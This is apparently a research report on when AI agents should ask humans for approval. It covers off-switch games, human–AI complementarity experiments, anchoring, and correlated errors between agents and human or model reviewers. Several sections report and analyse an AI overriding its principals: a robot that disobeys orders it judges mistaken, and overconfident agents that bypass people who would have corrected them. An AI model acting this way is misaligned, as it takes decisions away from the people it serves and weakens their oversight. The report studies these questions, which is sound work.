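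Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out a formula for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if someone overruled it just as often but at random. The other term is the benefit of being overruled by someone who responds to the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

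The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler couldn't diagnose a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The basic model gives the same result, since h is well below p.

The robot decides whether to ask using its own estimates of how good the action is and how reliable the person is, so an overconfident robot will bypass people who would have corrected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't fix overconfidence by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot wait more but reduces the value it produces, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

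### Learning what the person wants

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns the person's preferences. The person first chooses between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and sends these choices to the robot. The robot uses them to estimate how much the person values each option, then decides whether to make a new recipe, leave the old one alone or let the person decide.

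They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational person as someone who deliberately chooses the worse option, which they find counterintuitive. This hardly matters for a single yes-or-no decision, because the only wrong choice is also the worst one. They instead model a boundedly rational person, who makes random errors when comparing two options. This person often confuses options of similar value but rarely makes a large mistake.

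If the person makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty about their preferences, letting them decide is never the best choice. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should let them decide depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's error. For example, suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 10. It should let the person decide only if their error has a standard deviation below about 9. If the robot's standard deviation doubles to 20, that threshold rises to about 33.

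Benavoli and colleagues also included a penalty for communication. With this penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never waits, even for a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot waits only when the expected improvement is at least as large as the penalty, as in the basic model.

In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never let the person decide, while three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulations illustrate the theorem well, but they don't show how often a language-model agent would bypass its user.

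### When each side knows something different

In all these versions, the person knows how good the action is, even if they make mistakes in judging it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a person wants help deleting some files and knows which version of an operating system is running. The agent has code for the job and knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

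| System version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent never asks, the best it can average is 1/2. If it always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern, so their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best arrangement is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. This raises the average to 7/4, because a person who can't tell which code is which no longer gets the chance to block legacy code on version 1.0.

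An information question would do better still. If the agent could ask which version was running, it would run the code only when it was compatible, and the average would be 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They also show that a side can decide alone if it already knows everything the other knows, even if neither knows all the relevant facts.

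Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent ask less, even though the basic model predicts that a more reliable person should get more questions. This happens because new information changes which division of the work is best, and the total benefit never falls as a result. The proofs assume free questions, a single decision and a rational person.

### Do people still add accuracy?

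Most experiments on people working with AI have tested setups closer to always asking the human than to asking selectively. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

People and AI working together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI were more accurate. When people were more accurate, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

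Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the review, show both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate throughout. People alone were 55% accurate at identifying fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

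These results match the basic model on the direction of the effect, but they come from older AI systems and provide little evidence on selective asking. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance how to divide the task between the person and the AI. Their average effect was a gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people have repeatedly made decisions worse where the AI is already stronger, unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. It relies heavily on the same meta-analysis, so it adds little evidence.

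People in these experiments also had little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval around that figure includes zero.

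No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback does help, the h a designer measures in a reviewer's first week may be too low. Telling reviewers how their past approvals turned out might raise h.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closer to selective asking. Participants judged three patient cases alone and then six with an AI system's predictions. Researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the predictions or selective predictions, where the system withholds those it is unsure about. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, but led people to miss more conditions. A single value of h would hide that trade-off. However, the experiment varied when people received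 advice, not when they were asked to decide.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested selective asking more directly. The researchers collected answers to the same questions from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and from more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. They then calculated what would have happened if the AI had handed some of its decisions to the humans. They used 40% of the questions to choose the rules for when to hand over, and tested those rules on the other 952.

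The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9%. The best rules for choosing between their answers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, and kept the AI's answer almost every time. These rules also used the people's stated confidence, which an agent could learn only by asking, so it would sometimes have to ask people and then ignore their answers.

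The questions that matter here are the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. On these, the people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, about half the gap in their average accuracy. Handing all of them to people would still have lowered accuracy, so it would not have been worthwhile even if the people's time were free.

Still, on 8.9% of all questions the AI was wrong and the people were right, so a perfect rule for when to ask them could have raised accuracy by almost 9 percentage points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though people were slightly more accurate than the AI on one of those tasks (83.3% to 81.7%).

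The study was far too small to show reliably that a gain of 0.4 points was real, and it tested only one AI model. Its participants also weren't experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 68.2% for the AI, and specialists might have done much better. The result is good evidence against sending such questions to whoever is available, but it doesn't show whether an agent should ask a specialist, or ask users about their own files.

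## What should happen to the ask rate as the agent gets better?

In the basic model, an agent should ask less often as it gets better. Its required confidence doesn't depend on p, so fewer cases fall below it as the agent improves. For the agent deciding whether to delete folders, with h = 0.95, L = 100 and c = 2, the required confidence stays at 0.93. The table shows how the ask rate changes as the agent's weakest cases improve, with p always spread evenly over the range.

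| Range of p | Ask rate | Average loss if the agent never asks | Average loss if it follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1 | 65% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 53% | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 30% | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.93 to 1 | 0% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Between the first row and the third, the ask rate falls by about half, but the benefit of being able to ask falls from 4.2 minutes per decision to less than half a minute.

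Some improvements leave the ask rate unchanged. If the agent's accuracy on a group of folders rises from 60% to 90%, it should still ask about all of them. If its accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, it didn't need to ask about any of them even before the improvement. The ask rate can also fall with no gain in accuracy. An agent that is 90% sure of every folder should ask about all of them. If it learns to separate the half it can be certain of from the half where it is right 80% of the time, its average accuracy is still 90%, but it should ask only about the uncertain half.

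Experiments with robots fit the prediction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which a language model scores several possible actions and the robot asks a person for help if more than one passes a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off so the robot would succeed on 85% of tasks. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E.

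*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) improved the planning method rather than the model, by splitting each mission into sub-tasks. Using GPT-3.5 without human help, its planner found a correct plan for 93% of the hardest missions, compared with 14% for an earlier planner called SayCan. When it could ask for help, it asked significantly less often than KnowNo.

There is less evidence about office work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and coding agents, using data in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. It assumes that the most capable agents escalate 1% of the time and the least capable 3%.

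### Longer tasks and higher stakes

People often give a better agent harder work, which can take more steps, so the number of questions per task can rise even as the ask rate per step falls. For example, an agent that asks on 20% of steps asks 4 questions in a 20-step task. A better agent that asks on only 5% of steps asks 8 questions in a 160-step task.

The share of steps that need help can be much lower than the share of trials that do. In a KnowNo experiment where a robot arm sorted three food items, the robot needed help on 58% of steps but in 92% of trials. If each of three steps independently had a 58% chance of needing help, almost the same share of trials, 93%, would need help at least once.

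Harder tasks lower p, and more important ones raise L. Suppose the folder agent improves until p is spread between 0.90 and 1, which cuts its ask rate to 30%. If its owner then gives it folders worth 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the ask rate rises to 48%. If these folders are also hard enough that p is again spread between 0.80 and 1, the ask rate reaches 74%, higher than before the agent improved.

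Larger tasks may also include more work that the agent can do without help. Wang and colleagues show that this can lead the agent to ask sooner and increase demand on the human.

### Facts that only the person knows

As Dong and colleagues argued, becoming more capable doesn't give an agent facts that only the user knows. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and measured whether they noticed. The frontier models it tested completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it.

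The ask rate should not fall to zero as the agent improves if some decisions depend on facts that only the person knows. Suppose the agent can only guess on a tenth of folders because they depend on a fact that only the developer knows. If p for the remaining folders is spread between 0.80 and 1, the overall ask rate is about 69%. Raising the lower end to 0.90 reduces it to 37%, and even an agent that is perfect on the other folders should ask on about 10% of folders overall. As the agent improves, information questions make up a larger share of the questions it asks.

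### The remaining cases may be harder for the human too

The folders that a good agent is still unsure about may also be hard for people. If the person is right about 92% of those folders rather than 95%, the confidence the agent needs to act without asking drops from 0.93 to 0.90, and the better agent's ask rate falls from 30% to zero.

Whether asking people still helps depends on how far the agent's accuracy falls on hard cases compared with theirs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and members of the public checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of the people judged 80.6% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and the people's to 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

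In the study by Xu and colleagues described in the previous section, people instead did worse than the AI on the questions it was least confident about. The sentence-checking AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and its errors overlapped less with people's. But each human answer combined the votes of about five people, so an agent that asked just one person would probably gain less.

The mix of cases can also affect the person's accuracy. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on the type of case they received most often. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. As an agent learns to handle some types of case alone, the cases it still asks about may become more uniform, which could lower h. Reviewers may also check less carefully once the agent is usually right.

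A failed attempt by the agent can also make a case harder. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. An AI agent handled standardised chats, fewer than 10% of the total, and workers took over when it ran into trouble. The workers maintained service quality when the problem was beyond the AI's technical ability, but when the system handed over a customer who was already frustrated, they were less effective, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Taking over earlier, on their own initiative, limited the damage. So an agent that becomes persistent enough to attempt harder cases may need to ask earlier in each one, even if it asks about fewer of them.

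### When the agent misjudges its own progress

The ask rate depends on how accurate the agent believes it is, and that belief may not keep up with its actual accuracy. Suppose an update is meant to halve the folder agent's chance of error in every case, which would raise the range of p from 0.80–1 to 0.90–1. The table shows what happens if the agent's belief about the update is right or wrong.

| Actual errors | Errors the agent believes it makes | Ask rate | Average loss |
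|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 65% | 5.8 |
| Halved | Halved | 30% | 4.6 |
| Halved | Unchanged | 65% | 5.2 |
| Unchanged | Halved | 30% | 7.0 |

An agent that improves without knowing it keeps asking on 65% of decisions. Its average loss is 5.2, slightly worse than the 5.0 it would get by never asking. An agent that wrongly believes it has improved cuts its asking to 30% of decisions and loses more than it did before the update. An agent that has improved and knows it also asks on 30%, so a falling ask rate isn't evidence of progress unless someone also checks the results.

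*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The small model continually updates an estimate of its chance of success and asks for help when the expected benefit is large enough. The paper proves a limit on how much worse this method can do than the best policy, and the limit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. In simulations, the method fails when calibration is poor.

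### Garicano's hierarchy of knowledge

So far, this report has treated the agent's competence as fixed. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) treats it as something an organisation chooses. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This arrangement, which economists call management by exception, makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who knows how to solve it.

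A simplified version of the trade-off is that a worker should learn to solve a type of problem if

(how often it comes up) × (cost of asking each time) > cost of learning to solve it

Suppose a fault occurs 10 times a year, asking a specialist takes 6 minutes, and learning and practicing the fix takes 45 minutes a year. Asking every time would take 60 minutes a year, so the worker should learn. If a chat system cuts each question to 3 minutes, asking takes 30 minutes a year, so the worker should ask. If a better manual then cuts the learning time to 20 minutes a year, the worker should learn.

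Workers therefore ask less when knowledge is easier to acquire and more when communication is easier. The basic model also predicts more questions when c falls, but in Garicano's model, workers who can ask easily also have less reason to learn. Similarly, a team that can answer an agent's questions in seconds has little reason to write down the answers for it, so the agent may keep asking the same questions.

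Data from manufacturers support both predictions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Software that gave workers and plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy, and data networks were associated with less. The results held when the researchers used differences in telecommunication costs between countries, which individual firms don't control. However, autonomy is only an indirect measure of how often people ask.

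*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to the hierarchy and shows that improving the AI can reverse who asks whom for help. When the AI knows about as much as the workers did, it takes over routine work and the most knowledgeable people help it with the exceptions. When it knows as much as the specialists did, the least knowledgeable people ask it for help, while the most knowledgeable still use it for routine work.

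These models rank everyone's knowledge on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption. Its humans and AI systems can each solve some problems that the other can't, so even a very capable AI may have reason to ask someone who knows less overall. The hierarchy models also assume that workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, but an AI agent may not know when it has failed.

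### A robot that learns what its owner wants

An agent that works with the same person for long enough may learn to estimate what they want more accurately than their instructions express it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when such a robot should stop following orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders a worse action by mistake, and the robot estimates the weights from past orders.

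The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action ordered]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so a robot can improve on the person's decisions only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should obey every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to follow only correct orders, so its obedience falls towards 80% if the person orders the best action 80% of the time. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from the robot's autonomy, but the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

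Obedience differs from the ask rate because, in this model, the robot receives an order every round and giving one takes no time. Once the robot knows the weights, it learns nothing from another order, so if giving orders took time, the robot should stop asking for them.

Before that point, knowing the person well can be a reason to ask more. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that pays for an expert's answer and can correct it before using it. The system learned what corrections to make, and in four tests it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers as given. In the folder example, if the agent could correct a reviewer's habitual mistakes well enough to raise h from 0.85 to 0.95, its ask rate should rise from 15% to 65%. Correcting answers this way works for advice but not for approval requests.

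The case for disobedience depends on the robot modeling the person's preferences correctly. Suppose a robot that books flights considers price but not departure time, and its owner likes cheap flights but refuses to travel at night. The robot learns that the owner likes low prices, treats each order for a more expensive daytime flight as a mistake, and books the night flight. More orders can't fix this because the robot's model leaves out departure time. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too much, and the autonomy advantage could become negative. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still reached the greatest possible advantage, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

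A wrong belief about how often the person makes mistakes can also mislead the robot. Milli and colleagues show that a robot avoids this problem if it picks the weights that make the past orders most likely, because its actions are then the same whatever error rate it assumes. The robot that would be best under a correct model can still be misled by a wrong error rate.

The simpler robot can also test for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under some set of weights. If too many orders fail, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The flight-booking robot would notice a problem if its owner ordered a mid-priced flight, since no preference about price alone would make that the best choice. It wouldn't notice one if the owner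 ordered the most expensive flight, because a preference for higher prices would explain that order.

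## What if the human and the agent make the same mistakes?

In the basic model, the value of asking depends on how often the agent and the person are each right, but not on whether they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter a great deal for approval requests. If a misleading folder name fools both the agent and the reviewer, the reviewer will approve deleting the folder, however accurate they are about other folders.

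### Counting the shared errors

In a task with two options, such as deleting a folder or keeping it, the agent proposes one and a person approves or rejects the proposal. Let q be the probability that the proposal is wrong, e the probability that the person misjudges it, and J the probability that both happen. Approving a wrong proposal loses L, and rejecting a correct one loses R.

An agent that acts alone loses qL on average. If it asks, the person approves a wrong proposal with probability J and rejects a right one with probability e − J, so the expected loss is JL + (e − J)R. The value of asking, before subtracting the cost of the question, is the difference:

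qL − eR − J(L − R)

When L = R, the last term is zero and the value is (q − e)L, the accuracy gap of the basic model. When a wrong rejection does less harm than a missed error (R < L), the value also depends on which proposals the person misjudges, because rejecting a right proposal loses only R and accepting a wrong one loses L.

In the folder example, a wrong deletion loses 100, and a wrong rejection loses 5 because it leaves some junk in place. Suppose the agent and the reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time. The value of asking is then 9.5 − 95J, where J is the probability that both are wrong. J equals 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

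| Error correlation, ρ | Both wrong, J | Wrong proposals rejected | Requests approved | Value before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% | 82% | 8.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 45% | 91% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The reviewer is right 90% of the time in every row. A two-minute question is worth asking as long as the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the agent's is below about 0.77, although comparing h with p alone would suggest that asking is never worthwhile. Even a reviewer who is wrong twice as often as the agent (e = 0.2) is worth 7.1 if their errors are independent.

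The reviewer in the last row considers every request and still approves all of them. The approval rate alone would not distinguish this reviewer from one who approves without looking.

The basic formula also reappears if the person errs only on cases that the agent gets wrong too. J then equals e, and the value is (q − e)L whatever R is. So when rejections do little harm, the basic model describes the worst case. With h = 0.95, c = 2 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1, the agent should ask about 65% of folders under the basic model, and 88% if the person's errors are independent of the agent's in each case.

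The effect reverses when blocking a right action does more harm than allowing a wrong one, as it might with an urgent repair. If the reviewer is exactly as accurate as the agent, the value of asking simplifies to (q − J)(L − R). This is never positive when R is larger than L, so the reviewer isn't worth asking, however much their mistakes differ from the agent's.

### Cases that are hard for both

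Shared errors can arise even if neither side influences the other, because some cases are harder. Suppose a quarter of the folders have no useful labels. The agent and the reviewer are each wrong about 40% of these and never wrong about the rest, so both still have an overall error rate of 10%. If they err independently on the folders without useful labels, they are both wrong about 16% of them, or 4% of all folders. That is four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all folders, and the correlation between their errors is 1/3.

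The agent should ask only about the unlabelled folders, where the reviewer makes the most mistakes. Each question there is worth 22.8 before subtracting the time it takes, but would be worth 35.7 if the reviewer were still right about 90% of those folders.

Shared difficulty matters even when L = R and J drops out of the formula. If both kinds of mistake lose 100, asking about an unlabelled folder is worth nothing, because the reviewer is no more accurate there than the agent. If the reviewer judged 90% of such folders correctly, asking would be worth 30. Like h, e and J should be measured on the cases the agent would send.

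### Where the correlation comes from

Researchers studied this problem in human experts long before they studied it in AI. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) quotes an earlier list of reasons why experts agree: they work from the same data, they have similar training, and they hear each other's opinions. All three can apply to an agent and its reviewer. The reviewer may see only the agent's summary of the folder. Both may have learned the same mistaken rule from a programming forum. And the reviewer sees the agent's answer in the approval request before forming their own.

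Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus random noise. In their model, agreement depends most on how strongly the pieces of evidence are correlated with each other. Two experts who look at entirely different evidence will still agree if that evidence has a common origin. For example, the agent may rely on a folder's name and the reviewer on a note inside it. If the same careless colleague wrote both, the agent and the reviewer are likely to make the same mistake. A reviewer who checks when someone last opened the files has a better chance of catching it.

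Noise lowers the correlation in this model, so a careless reviewer's errors will overlap less with the agent's. But carelessness also raises e, and a low correlation is useful only if the reviewer is reasonably accurate.

### How much a second opinion adds

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much several correlated estimates of the same quantity are worth. They expressed the answer as the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise. If k sources are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, this number is

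n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between sources' errors is ρ = 0.5, two sources are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones and ten are equivalent to 1.82. Adding more sources never brings the total to 2, because the limit is 1/ρ. A decision maker who kept asking independent sources would eventually know as much as Howard's clairvoyant, who has perfect information. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of information from correlated sources can level off far below the value of perfect information. An agent that sends the same request to three members of one team may therefore learn little from the second and third replies.

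Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its sales of advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as correlated as their forecasts, all 13 together would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That probably understates their worth, since good forecasters also agree when they are right.

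The same research suggests that a less accurate reviewer can be the better choice if they think less like the agent. Suppose the agent's estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. One reviewer is equally accurate, but their estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the agent's. Another reviewer's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and only 0.2 with the agent's. Averaging the agent's estimates with the first reviewer's raises the correlation with the truth to 0.63, and averaging them with the second reviewer's raises it to 0.71.

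### Are people's mistakes different from a machine's?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured these correlations by having 145 people and five kinds of image classifier sort 1,200 photographs, distorted at four levels of noise, into 16 categories. Some pictures that nearly every person got wrong were easy for the classifiers, and vice versa.

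The estimated correlation between the underlying scores that two judges gave to the possible answers was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. If the judges are equally accurate, Clemen and Winkler's formula implies that a person and a machine together are worth 1.43 independent judges, while two people are worth only 1.18.

These correlations are between scores, and correlations between errors are lower. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time in a two-option task and their scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 between their scores corresponds to about 0.18 between their errors, and 0.7 corresponds to about 0.41. In the folder example, a reviewer would be worth about 7 at the lower correlation and about 5 at the higher one.

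Steyvers and colleagues call a person and a machine complementary if together they are more accurate than either two people or two machines. They show that this happens only when the person and the machine have fairly similar accuracy, though the gap can be larger when the two are less correlated. Adding a machine to a person sometimes improved accuracy more than adding a second person did, even when the machine was the less accurate of the two.

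This is good evidence that people and those classifiers made different kinds of mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about agents, for two reasons. The classifiers were older image models, and people may share more mistakes with a language model trained on human writing. The method also combined the two answers statistically, using confidence ratings and a set of images with known labels, and could overrule either answer. A person who can only approve or reject a proposal has no such help in deciding whose judgment to trust.

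### Seeing the agent's answer first

The person and the machine in that study judged each image separately. In an approval request, the person sees the agent's answer first and may adjust their judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an idea of how strongly people's answers can become correlated with an AI's when they see its estimate. Pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with an AI system's estimate. In their final answers, they gave an average weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's estimate influenced their answers whether or not it improved them.

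Suppose the expert's and the AI's original errors are independent and equally large. With those weights, the errors in the expert's final answer have a correlation of about 0.62 with the AI's. They are also about 30% smaller than the expert's original errors, because averaging cancels some of the noise. So seeing the AI's answer can make a person more accurate but less useful for catching the AI's mistakes.

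Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether people should make a judgment before seeing an AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, versus 65% for those who judged first. The difference came mainly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health and findings that radiologists often disagree on. For critical findings, the rates were closer, at 67% and 65%.

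The effect on accuracy is clearest for findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the correct answers are most reliable there.

| | Saw the AI's answer first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reviewers who judged first caught slightly more of the AI's errors but wrongly rejected slightly more of its correct answers. Which order is better depends on L and R. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of its proposals and its reviewers perform as in the table. With L = 100 and R = 5, review is worth 6.3 if they judge first and 6.0 if they see the proposal first. If R is also 100, review is worth 1.2 if they judge first and 2.6 if they see the proposal first. The differences in the table are no larger than the study's margin of error, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Overall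 accuracy was 90% and 91% in the two groups, lower than the AI's 94%.

Judging first had no clear effect on the time taken. But the radiologists who did so changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI, so a person's own early answer can also become an anchor.

Results from other experiments differ on how much the order matters. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which it slightly improved predictions, and one that found no difference. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a review of this research, notes that people who see the AI's answer first are faster and more confident, and that experts who judge first tend to make less use of advice that is better than their own judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before seeing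 a language model's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a wrong first answer.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the affected scans as unremarkable without the false markings but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. But each group made only 30 such readings per condition, and a larger experiment found an effect even among experts. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists in that experiment rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system's suggestion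 was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

People can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined radiologists giving a second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI system rather than another person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because its first opinions included more false alarms.

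The agent can avoid anchoring the person by hiding its proposal. It asks which of several folders can be deleted, and deletes a folder only if the person's answer matches its own. The formula for the value of asking stays the same, since the agent still acts only when both agree, but J should be closer to its value for independent errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for a similar procedure, in which a human and an AI system first judge each case separately, and claims that it is better than giving people AI advice in almost all practical uses with trained decision makers.

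This suits short questions with a few possible answers. It is much harder to use for a 500-line code change, because the reviewer would have to write their own version to compare. The reviewer could instead decide in advance what a correct change must do and which tests it must pass.

### Replacing the reviewer with another model

Developers sometimes have a second language model check the agent's proposals, which saves human time. The same formula applies, with e as the second model's error rate. The main concern is that J may be high.

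*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. When a question has more than two options, this is the overlap that matters, because a mistaken reviewer will approve a wrong proposal only if it matches their own wrong answer.

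Choosing a reviewer model from another company helps only a little. On those questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. So as models improve, each may make fewer errors but catch a smaller share of another's. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers they would have given themselves, and marked down stronger models for being right where the grader was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate of each pair of models on questions with known answers. The same check would directly estimate J for an agent and a human reviewer, provided the reviewer answers before seeing the agent's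 proposal.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

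A correlation between numerical forecasts isn't the same as one between right and wrong approvals, and newer models may differ. But if the errors in the folder example had a correlation of 0.77, a model as accurate as the agent would be worth about 2 as a reviewer, compared with 8.55 if its errors were independent. It may still be worth using, since its check takes almost none of a person's time. It would miss about 79% of the agent's wrong deletions, though, so it could still be worth asking a human who makes different mistakes after the model approves.

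## How does approval without checking change the optimal ask rate?

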